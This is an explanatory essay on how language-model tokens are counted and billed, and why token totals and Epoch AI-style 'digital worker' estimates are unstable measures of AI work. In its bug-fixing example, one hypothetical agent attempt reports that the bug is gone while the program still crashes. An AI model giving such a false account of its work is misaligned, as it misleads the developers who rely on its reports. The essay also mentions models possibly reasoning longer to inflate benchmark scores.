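# Reasoning tokens and the instability of token counts as a measure of AI work

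## Tokens, work and the requirements of a unit

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives, one token at a time. Companies that sell access to such models mostly charge by the token, so token counts exist for nearly everything AI does, and people use those counts to measure how much work AI is doing. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for metering AI services, cites figures from China's National Data Administration that put daily use at more than 140 trillion tokens by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. Whether this 1,400-fold rise means that AI did 1,400 times as much work depends on what a token is and what one means by work. So does whether it makes sense to restate token counts as a number of human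 workers, as the research group Epoch AI has done.

### How text becomes tokens

Before a model reads a text, a separate and much simpler program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes two stages in building a tokenizer, training and segmentation. In training, an algorithm goes through a large collection of text and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together, until the list of pieces, called the vocabulary, reaches the size the engineers want. In segmentation, the tokenizer applies those merges to new text, so frequent strings tend to become single tokens and rare ones are split into several. This is a compromise between using single characters and using whole words as tokens. Single characters would need only a tiny vocabulary, but texts would become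 very long sequences of pieces that each carry little meaning. Whole words would keep the sequences short, but the vocabulary would be huge and would still lack some words.

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) demonstrates the company's tokenizer on the sentence "tiktoken is great!". The version for GPT-4 splits it into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it. The version for GPT-4o also produces six tokens, but splits "tiktoken" into "t", "ikt" and "oken". For other texts the totals often differ, so the same text can have different lengths for different models. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, but only for rough estimates of English text.

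### Token classes and the bill

Providers sort tokens into classes because some cost more to process than others. An input token is one that the model reads. Input includes the user's question, any accompanying instructions and documents, and, in a longer exchange, the earlier conversation, which the software sends again at each step. A cached token is an input token that the provider has already processed, so it can reuse the stored computation and charge a lower price. An output token is one that the model generates. A reasoning token is an output token that the model generates while working towards its answer. Providers often hide reasoning tokens from the user but still bill for them.

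Hidden reasoning tokens can make up most of a model's output. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows the usage record of a sample request with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. Of the output tokens, 1,024 were for reasoning and the other 162 were for everything else, including the answer.

The bill for a request is price times quantity, summed over the classes. OpenAI writes the formula out in its rate card for business customers:

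cost = (fresh input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Prices are in dollars per million tokens, so token counts have to be entered in millions. Cached tokens and reasoning tokens can both be counted twice by mistake. According to a reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the input total in a usage record already includes the cached tokens, so one has to subtract them before applying the full input price. The output total likewise already includes reasoning tokens, so they need no fourth term.

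For GPT-6 Astra the three prices are $10, $1 and $50, so the sample request costs about six cents, of which a little over five cents pays for text the user never reads. OpenAI's *Pricing* also lists two charges that this estimate omits: $12.50 per million tokens for writing input into the cache, and a separate per-call charge for web searches.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model is a language model that generates reasoning tokens before it answers, to break a problem into parts, try more than one approach and recover from mistakes. Developers can usually adjust how much the model reasons through a reasoning effort setting, which on OpenAI's models can run from "none" to "xhigh". Depending on the problem, a response may contain anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If the model reaches its output limit while still reasoning, the customer may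 pay for a response with no visible answer. An agent is a model that works in repeated steps. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, describes a loop in which the agent software calls the model and runs any tool the model requests, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The software then appends the result to the text so far and calls the model again with all of it, repeating until some stopping condition holds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more narrowly, requiring that they also make plans to achieve goals and act with little or no human oversight. The loop matters for counting tokens because each pass sends the accumulated history to the model again.

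### Four things that "AI work" can mean

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that crashes a program. The first attempt ends with a patch and a message that the bug is gone, but the program still crashes. The second reaches its token budget, the maximum number of tokens the developer allows for one attempt, and stops without a patch. The third produces a patch that stops the crash, and the program's tests pass. The token numbers below are hypothetical, but the prices come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model: $8 per million fresh input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

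| Attempt | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 600,000 | 20,000 | $1.24 | patch, still crashes |
| 2 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | $1.80 | no patch |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | $0.70 | patch, tests pass |
| Total | 120,000 | 1,900,000 | 60,000 | $3.74 | one bug fixed |

If work means activity, the agent's work was the 60,000 tokens the model generated, half of them in the attempt that delivered nothing. Including input tokens raises the total to 2.08 million, so even a measure of activity depends on which classes of token are counted.

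If work means resources used, the amount of work is either the $3.74 spent or the computation behind that sum. Cached tokens make up 91% of all the tokens in the table and 10% of the cost, while output tokens make up 3% of the tokens and 64% of the cost. A total that adds the classes together is therefore a poor measure of spending. Spending is itself only a rough guide to computation, since OpenAI charges $25 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra when customers submit work in batches, $50 at the standard rate and $100 in its fast mode. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, lists points scored per million tokens but warns in its appendix that token counts do not show the number of arithmetic operations or the energy used.

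If work means results produced, the agent delivered two patches, one with a false message of success. If it means results that have passed a check, the agent delivered one. This second count is meaningful only if the check is stated. Here the check is the program's test suite, and a colleague who reads the passing patch line by line might still reject it.

These notions differ whenever an attempt fails, and they are easy to confuse. In *The Agentic Work Unit*, the business software company Salesforce objects that tokens "only measure how much an AI talks" and proposes its own unit, defined as one discrete task that an AI agent accomplishes. But the same passage also counts processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning or, above all, invoking a tool. By that definition, the two failed attempts on the bug would add units every time the agent opened a file or ran a command, and would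 probably add more than the attempt that worked. Salesforce reports 2.4 billion of these units to date, a figure that measures activity rather than results, though in larger pieces than tokens.

### What a unit of work has to do

A human-equivalent conversion restates an amount of AI activity as the human hours or workers that would do the same work. In its simplest form it is a single division:

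H = N / k

N is the number of tokens, k is the conversion factor in tokens per hour of human work, and H is the answer in hours. Say a competent developer would need two hours to fix the bug in the table. The agent's 60,000 output tokens then imply k = 30,000. Had the third attempt come first, the same fix would have taken 10,000 tokens, and k would be 5,000. Counting input tokens as well, for all three attempts, gives a k of about a million for the same two hours of human work.

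So the conversion needs a factor, k, that stays roughly constant across models, tasks, settings and time. Any large total, such as a national figure, combines many models, tasks and settings. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning effort setting does not change a model's price per token but can change how many tokens it uses. Comparing 2024 with 2026 also assumes that k stayed roughly constant while reasoning models and agents came into wide use.

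The factor k, the number of tokens AI uses per hour of human work, can vary between tasks, but an average k is reliable only for the mix of work on which it was measured. If h is the hours of human work that a given kind of task represents, the total number of tokens is the sum of h × k over all kinds. Dividing that total by the average of k, weighted by hours, gives the correct number of hours. But the average changes when the mix does. If short questions take 10,000 tokens per human hour, agent tasks take a million, and agent tasks account for 10% of the hours, the average is 109,000. If agent tasks grow to 20% of the hours while the total amount of work stays the same, the average becomes 208,000, and an analyst who still divides by 109,000 will report that AI's workforce has nearly doubled.

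How close to constant the factor must be depends on what the estimate is for. If the true factor could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range, the safest single choice is the geometric midpoint, which can still be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. That might be accurate enough to tell thousands of workers from billions, but not to decide whether a company's agents did more work this quarter than last.

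Aun and colleagues, who study how to meter AI services, note that a token, unlike a bit, is not a fixed quantity of information or of anything comparable. They want a meter's readings to add up across requests, to be independent of what else the machine is serving, and to match the resources consumed exactly. They prove that no meter can do all three, because a chip serves many requests together and each one's share of the computation falls as more join. Their solution is a reference unit that keeps the first two properties and has a declared margin of error, much as an electricity meter has an accuracy class. A unit for human-equivalent conversion does not need the third property, because it has to track human hours rather than chip time. That is harder, but such a unit would also benefit from a declared margin of error.

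The other requirement is that the count must not rise when only verbosity rises. If one model answers a question correctly in 300 tokens and another gives the same 300-token answer after 3,000 reasoning tokens, a token count credits the second with eleven times the work. Such differences are not mainly due to how tokenizers split text. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, counted one model's complete output, including its reasoning, with the tokenizers of several mainstream models. The counts differed by at most 10%, so the paper attributes the far larger gaps between models on its benchmark to how much the models write.

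A constant factor would correct for some of this, since a wordier model would have a larger k. The two requirements are still worth keeping apart, because length can change while the model, task and date stay the same, and the person who reports the count may also control the length. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) describes a belief in Silicon Valley that consuming more tokens is a sign of real work. Managing by that belief gives employees a reason to raise effort settings, paste in longer documents and let agents run longer. Pages of commentary around the patch would not help fix the developer's bug, but the developer would gain by asking for them if the unit counted them.

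## Estimating numbers of human workers from token counts

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied H = N / k to OpenAI and published its inputs and code. It estimated that OpenAI could put about 7 million "human-equivalent digital workers" to work on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The group calls this a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. It made the estimate as a first step in an argument about economic growth. If AI could fully stand in for people, the workforce could grow as fast as the stock of AI chips, which can double within a year, and the economy might speed up accordingly.

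### Counting the tokens

The numerator is the number of tokens GPT-5 generates in a day, which Epoch AI estimated separately from OpenAI's hardware and from its message traffic.

The group started its hardware estimate from reporting by The Information, a technology news site, and inferred that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s, of which 44%, or about 480,000, ran trained models for users. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit of AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists its rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, 480,000 H100s would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a day. Chips that serve users run far below their rated speed, so the group assumed 5 to 30% of it, which lowers the total to around 10²⁵ FLOP.

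Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to generate each token, at two operations per parameter. That makes 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing 10²⁵ operations a day by this range gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI reports as 10 to 100 trillion.

The traffic estimate is based on message counts and uses no hardware figures. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier, and at that growth rate it would have reached about 4 billion by September. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) brings the total to 20 trillion. Four thousand tokens is about 3,000 words, far longer than most chat replies, so the average presumably includes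 reasoning tokens or resent text from earlier in the conversation.

Mixing the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. To check that this was plausible, Epoch AI compared it with the 980 trillion tokens Google's models handled in July 2025, which it put at around 35 trillion a day. But Google reports tokens processed, which normally means input as well as output, while the OpenAI estimate is of tokens generated, so the comparison is at best a check on the order of magnitude.

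Mixing the two estimates also hides that they measure different things. The hardware estimate is an upper limit on what OpenAI could run, and the traffic estimate is a guess at what its customers asked for. This does no harm while the two roughly agree, but it starts to matter when a model changes how many tokens it uses on a task.

### Thinking speed and task cost

Epoch AI first estimated the number of tokens in one worker's day from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, because counting only the words people speak or write would miss most of their mental work. Over an eight-hour day that is 182,400 words, or around 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

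This estimate treats a token of GPT-5's output as equivalent to a token of human thought, which the group itself doubted. The ratio between the two depends on the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

So the group also estimated how many tokens a model uses to do a day of a person's work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has a collection of mostly software tasks for which it knows how long a skilled person needs. One might be a bug that takes a programmer an hour to find. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on one-hour tasks, so an eight-hour day corresponds to between 800,000 and 8 million tokens. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day corresponds to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

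Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and task-based estimates into a median of 7 million workers. That median implies 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, or about 340,000 an hour, which is close to the middle of the task-based range on a ratio scale. The task measurements alone would therefore have produced much the same central figure, and the thinking-speed method seems mostly to have widened the interval at the top. The thinking-speed estimate of 80 million is still well below the interval's upper end of 300 million, which can be reached only by dividing a token total far above 19 trillion by the thinking-speed rate.

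The group first cautioned that the 7 million could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because AI cannot do many tasks however much computation it uses. The number applies only to work AI can already perform. It also leaves out how fast the systems run, and it may overstate capacity on long documents, where memory speed rather than arithmetic limits the chips. The group noted that 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but around two orders of magnitude below the world's working population. If OpenAI put them all on AI research, they would vastly outnumber the roughly 10,000 people employed at the leading AI companies.

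It is also unclear how many of the tokens METR's tasks consumed were output. Epoch AI priced all 100,000 to 1 million of them at GPT-5's output rate of $10 per million, which gave $1 to $10 for an hour of work that would cost $50 to $100 from a software engineer. If some of those tokens were input re-read by an agent, dividing a count of generated tokens by them underestimates the number of human workers by an unknown factor.

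### Dividing by the brain

An older way to estimate the number of digital workers doesn't use tokens. It divides the available computing capacity by an estimate of the computation a human brain performs. A common but very uncertain estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ per day. At that rate, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would support around 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is about 70.

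Part of the gap arises because the token methods use an eight-hour day for each digital worker, while the brain calculation uses all 24 hours. Counting only working hours in the brain calculation triples its estimate to about 350,000, which is still just below the 90% interval.

The more basic problem is that the method estimates how many brains the chips could imitate if AI software were exactly as efficient as a brain, without reference to any task. It would give the same number of workers for a model that fixes a bug with a thousandth of the computation a programmer's brain uses and for a model that cannot fix the bug at all.

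Milkweed's *Compute as People* also starts from chip counts, but converts them to human work using tasks. It uses data on model use for tasks of known human length, API prices and the running cost of chips to estimate that half an hour on an H100 does one hour of expert work, again only on tasks that current models can solve. At that rate, the world's chips at the end of 2024, taken as 4 million H100 equivalents, could supply at most 8 million hours of human work every hour, compared with about a billion knowledge workers. The 480,000 chips in the OpenAI estimate would supply 960,000 hours of work per hour, equivalent to 2.9 million people working eight-hour days. This is near the bottom of the task-based range of 2.4 to 24 million. The two calculations are not fully independent, since both depend on how models perform on timed tasks, but the brain method's estimate is much further from the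 task-based range.

### A newer estimate and the current totals

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) estimated that the world's hardware could support 6.8 million "AI workers". It defines a worker as an agent that generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or 57.6 million output tokens a month. The calculation treats the compute needed for input as roughly zero, on the grounds that agents re-read most of it from the cache.

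That is almost the same number as 7 million, but the agreement is meaningless because one figure is for a single company and the other is for the whole world. At 01.me's rate, 6.8 million workers generate about 13 trillion output tokens a day, less than Epoch AI had attributed to OpenAI alone five months earlier. The two estimates also define a worker differently. 01.me defines one by generating speed, so if better chips and software let agents run at 200 tokens a second, each worker would use twice as many tokens and a given daily total would represent half as many workers, even though every task would finish sooner. Counting agent runtime as workdays has a similar weakness. OpenAI counted this way when its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays per human shift in August 2026, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).

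The token totals used in such calculations have grown several-fold since October 2025. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai, gave the company's total for all its products, and separate figures exist for its API.

| Whose tokens | Date | Reported figure | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | about 16 trillion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | over 100 trillion |
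| Google, API only | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 trillion |
| Google, API only | July 2026 | about 22 billion a minute | 32 trillion |
| Google, API only | October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 trillion |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | over 100 trillion a day | over 100 trillion |
| China, all providers | March 2026 | over 140 trillion a day | over 140 trillion |
| ByteDance's Doubao | August 2026 | over 180 trillion a day | over 180 trillion |

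The all-product figures come from Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026). The API figures come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The OpenAI line comes from a press report, CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. LatePost named OpenAI, Google and ByteDance as the only companies above 100 trillion tokens a day. The source for Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, is the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

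Officials and executives treat these totals as measuring more than traffic. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports that Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, called token use a key indicator of the AI industry's capacity to create value. In Fortune (2026), Liu makes a more modest claim about billing, describing tokens as "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand". Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption, with "many representing a problem being solved".

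At human thinking speed, the 2025 formula converts Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month into over 440 million workers, up from 67 million a year before. At 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, the rate behind the 7 million median, the result is about 40 million. But the formula requires generated tokens, and a provider's total of tokens processed will usually be mostly input once agents make up much of the traffic. Counting input may also account for part of the rise from the estimated 19 trillion at OpenAI in October to the reported 100 trillion in March.

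The mix of work behind the totals has changed too. OpenAI says that agentic work through Codex, its coding agent, now makes up 99.8% of the output tokens its own staff use each week. Nobody has shown that a conversion factor from 2025 still holds after that change. The published numbers also don't separate growth in tasks from growth in tokens per task. Pichai reports that daily requests in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, grew more than sevenfold in the year in which Google's total token count grew about sevenfold. These figures can't show whether tokens per request changed, because the token count covers every Google product, not just the app.

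### How many tokens make a workday?

The task-based method depends on one measured number, the tokens an AI system uses to do a given amount of human work. Estimates of it differed widely in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* covers how much electricity AI would need if it did a large share of the world's work. As first published, it used a figure of about 140 million tokens for an eight-hour human workday. Mo Putera, in a reply, gave its range as 40 to 1,300 million. Putera's own estimate was around 15 million, with a range of 7 to 30 million, which does not overlap with the first.

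Putera had not counted tokens either. The reply drew on examples from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm whose analysts use agents to build financial models, draw charts and turn spreadsheets into dashboards. By Putera's reading, eight hours of such work cost $7 to $30 in tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. SemiAnalysis's *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) puts the average price at $0.99 per million tokens, so that cost corresponds to about 7 to 30 million tokens.

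That average is far below the list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but it is consistent with the firm's usage. Its agents read about 300 tokens for every one they write, and more than 90% of what they read comes from the cache at $0.50 per million. If 270 of those 300 tokens are cached, the average price is $1.03 per million, and a cache share of 91% lowers it to $0.99. At the same ratio of reading to writing, a workday of 7 to 30 million tokens contains only about 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens, while a person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through 240,000 tokens in a workday.

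A good part of the original disagreement came from the price of tokens. The post had assumed about $5 per million tokens and, as its author acknowledged, ignored cached tokens. At that price, a workday's 140 million tokens would cost $700, more than the $400 a day that Putera suggested for a human professional. The revised post uses around 10 million tokens at around $1 per million. Because the post estimates electricity as a share of token cost, the correction cut its estimate of the energy needed per workday by a factor of about 70. Its current central estimate for a billion worker-equivalents is about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, or about 15% of the world's electricity use.

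The remaining difference is in the evidence. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* still keeps a long upper tail, partly because of METR's tests, where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, seemed to need a budget of tens of millions of tokens to manage tasks of a few human hours. Scaled up to a full day, that would fall within the original range of 40 to 1,300 million. But a token budget is a limit, not a measure of use, as the author acknowledges, and a benchmark gives nobody a reason to economise, whereas SemiAnalysis pays for its tokens. Its jobs may also be unusually easy for an agent because they are routine and simple to divide up and check. Putera expected work that depends on judgment or long familiarity with a company to need far more tokens.

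The author adds that eight one-hour tasks may use far fewer tokens than one eight-hour task, because the longer task requires more planning, context and backtracking. Human task time is only a loose guide to token use. METR's time horizons also often refer to tasks on which a model succeeds half the time, whereas a firm wants work it can accept.

For these reasons, the SemiAnalysis figure is the better guide to routine office work with the agents of spring 2026, but a poor guide to work in general. With the 7 million figure in mind, Putera judged that headline worker counts are "probably more misleading than helpful" to people who only skim them.

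One person's usage shows how much the choice matters. The heaviest user inside OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), or about 5 billion a day over 20 working days.

| Basis | Tokens per human workday | "Workers" behind 5 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 21,000 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 625 to 6,250 |
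| Agent speed, 01.me | 2.9 million | 1,700 |
| Putera's reply | 7 to 30 million | 170 to 710 |
| Original Forum post | 40 to 1,300 million | 4 to 125 |

The table also mixes types of token, because thinking speed and agent speed are rates of output, while the two Forum figures include everything the agent reads. If the user's tokens split 300 to 1 between input and output, like those at SemiAnalysis, the output is about 17 million tokens a day. That equals 69 workers by thinking speed and 6 by agent speed. Putera's figure, converted to output in the same way, still gives 170 to 710 workers. The thinking-speed method therefore gives the most workers when one counts all tokens, but fewer than Putera's figure when one counts only output.

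### When a model starts using four times as many tokens

Suppose a provider can generate 20 trillion tokens a day and customers use all of them. Its model needs 250,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 2 million for a workday, so it does the work of 10 million people. The provider then replaces it with a model that reasons at greater length. The new model does the same tasks equally well but uses four times as many tokens, with the same computation per token.

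If chips are the limit, the provider still generates 20 trillion tokens a day, but each workday of tasks now takes 8 million tokens, so the true number of workers falls to 2.5 million. If demand is the limit, because the provider can add chips and customers want exactly the same tasks as before, the provider still does the work of 10 million workers, and the token count rises to 80 trillion a day.

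| | True workers | Thinking speed | Task-based, old factor | Task-based, measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 million | 83 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| After, capacity fixed | 2.5 million | 83 million | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| After, demand fixed | 10 million | 333 million | 40 million | 10 million |

The thinking-speed method does not show the loss when capacity is fixed, and it shows a fourfold gain when demand is fixed. The method is attractive because it needs no tests and applies to any task. But its figure of 240,000 tokens a day is based only on people, so it cannot reflect changes in how models work. A task-based factor carried over from the old model produces the same two errors, although it was right for that model. Only remeasuring the factor on the new model gives the right result in both cases.

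The brain method fails in the same way when capacity is fixed, because the chips have not changed. If demand is fixed instead, its count of workers rises fourfold because the computation used does too.

Changes of this size do happen, and so far they have more often been decreases. Tunguz lists Claude Opus 4.5 as using 76% fewer tokens than an earlier Sonnet model from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 as using 74% fewer than Gemini 2.5, roughly a fourfold drop in each case. Opus 4.7 used 47% more than Opus 4.6. If the example is reversed and demand stays fixed, the estimated digital workforce shrinks by three quarters as soon as customers switch to a model that uses a quarter as many tokens, even though every task still gets done.

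The two cases in the example correspond to the two ways of estimating OpenAI's tokens. An analyst who starts from chips treats capacity as fixed and will miss the change when a model uses four times as many tokens per task. One who starts from messages will see the average message grow from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and report four times as many workers. Both need the tokens per task of the model actually running, and even on one kind of work, GPT-5 ranges from 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour.

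## Reasoning tokens and the length of equivalent answers

When a new model needs a quarter of its predecessor's tokens, as in some of the cases Tunguz lists, part of the saving usually comes from shorter reasoning, and the answers may look no different. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) collected 151 benchmark results and found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on. The number of reasoning tokens a model writes depends on the problem, how its developer trained it, which setting the customer chose and, to a surprising degree, chance.

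### How models learned to reason at length

Researchers showed in 2022 that language models do better on multi-step problems when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by default in 2024, and DeepSeek then did the same with R1, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download.

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model receives a problem with a known answer and generates many attempts, each with its own reasoning. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* points out that mathematics suits this method because a computer can check the result.

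If the check covers only the final answer, length costs nothing. Suppose that trying a second method rescues one attempt in a hundred. Training will favour the second method even though it adds a thousand tokens to the 99 attempts that did not need it. A developer who wants shorter reasoning has to put a price on tokens, for example with a reward of this simplified form:

reward = correct − λ × tokens

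Here "correct" is 1 or 0 and λ is the penalty per token. The second method raises the chance of success by 0.01 and adds a penalty of 1,000 × λ, so it is worth using only if λ is below 0.00001. A developer who sets λ slightly higher gets a model that skips it. The two models usually give the same answer to the same problem.

In practice, developers control reasoning length in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with an adjustable effort value and a penalty per token, which is close to the formula above. Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. DeepSeek trained several specialist models under different length penalties, then taught one model, DeepSeek-V4, to imitate them. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses a blunter method, in which the software interrupts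 the reasoning when the budget runs out. None of these methods guarantees that a model will do better on a particular problem when it reasons for longer.

The developer's costs also affect how many tokens a model uses. Nous Research compared open-weight and closed models in mid-2025, using about twenty prompts. Five were trivial questions, such as the capital of Australia. Every model answered them correctly, but the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average. Most open-weight models used about four times as many tokens as the most efficient closed ones, and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many. The gap was smaller on mathematics and smaller still on logic puzzles.

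On one of the mathematics problems, which asks for the largest number of apples on any of six trees, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. The sample solutions from both models reach the same answer, 220. The OpenAI model reasons in short phrases with little formatting and rechecks its result far less than DeepSeek-R1 does.

Nous Research attributes the pattern to developers' goals. Makers of closed models, who pay to run them, shortened the reasoning from version to version, while DeepSeek and Qwen let it grow, possibly to score higher on benchmarks. These motives are a guess, and the comparison used only twenty prompts. Openness itself can't be the cause, since gpt-oss-120b is open-weight and used the fewest tokens of any model on the trivial questions. Providers can also have a financial reason to lengthen reasoning, because those that bill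 for hidden reasoning earn more when there is more of it. Sun and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe this as a moral hazard.

Familiarity with a problem can also shorten reasoning. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, at low effort, solved two problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) in about 10 output tokens each. The problems in the same positions on the 2026 paper, which was too recent for the model to have seen in training, took 755 and 1,627 tokens. Moon treats this as a sign that the model was recalling the 2025 answers. A token count can therefore fall about a hundredfold because the solution was in the training text.

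### Effort settings and hidden reasoning

The number of effort settings differs by provider and model. OpenAI lists seven, from "none" to "max", but each model accepts only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none". A separate "pro" mode does more work on each request, all of it billed at the model's normal rates. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels, from "low" to "max". The default is "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and "high" for most other models. At every level, the model determines whether a request needs reasoning. Anthropic offers the same levels to ordinary users in a menu next to the send button. Google replaced the numerical thinking budget in Gemini 2.5 with a named thinking level in Gemini 3, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

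Effort levels such as "high" don't specify a token budget, so Sun and colleagues ask providers to state one for each level. Leaving the setting out doesn't make comparisons safer, because the default differs between models, and even a documented default may not behave as expected. Moon sent Claude Sonnet 5 all 30 problems of AIME 2026, five times each, once with effort explicitly set to "high" and once with the setting omitted. The two requests should have been equivalent, since Anthropic documents "high" as the default. The explicit version cost 8.0 cents a call and the other 7.0 cents, a 15% difference (95% interval for the difference: 0.2 to 2.0 cents). They produced 139 and 137 correct answers out of 150, respectively. Moon always queued the explicit request first, which might have had some effect.

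Users usually cannot read the reasoning they pay for. OpenAI returns the number of reasoning tokens but not their text, which stays encrypted even when a customer passes it back to the model for the next step. According to the reseller APIYI, Claude Opus 4.6 returns a summary of its reasoning by default, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an empty reasoning block unless the customer asks for a summary. *Reasoning*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its model-testing software, notes that full or summarised reasoning is available only in some cases.

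To estimate how much text was hidden, Nous Research divided the characters each model displayed by the tokens billed. Open-weight models displayed 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for a tokenizer and implies that nothing was hidden. Gemini models displayed about one, and OpenAI's models and most Claude models displayed about 0.3. Nous Research says companies hide the reasoning so that competitors can't train on it.

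Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for something whose buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, how much of it was needed. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part.

### When the cheaper model costs more

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how such differences affect bills by testing whether the model with the lower listed price is actually cheaper to use. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, they put 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks to eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, and MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics, visual puzzles, science, programming, factual recall and open-ended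 chat. They calculated the cost of each question with the usual billing formula, counting reasoning as output and applying no discount for cached tokens. They defined the listed price as the sum of the input and output prices per million tokens, which is $3.50 for Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 for GPT-5.2. They then compared all 28 pairs of models on every benchmark, and called the result a reversal when the model with the lower listed price had the higher bill.

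In the latest version, from May 2026, Chen and colleagues report reversals in 32% of comparisons, up from 21.8% in the first. It covers twelve tasks instead of nine, now including agent tasks, and GPT-5.4 replaces GPT-5.2 in the main example. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price is 80% below GPT-5.4's, yet it cost 38% more across all tasks. In the first version, it cost 22% more than GPT-5.2. Agent tasks probably explain much of the rise, because models differ in how many steps they take as well as in how long they reason, but the change of model may also have contributed.

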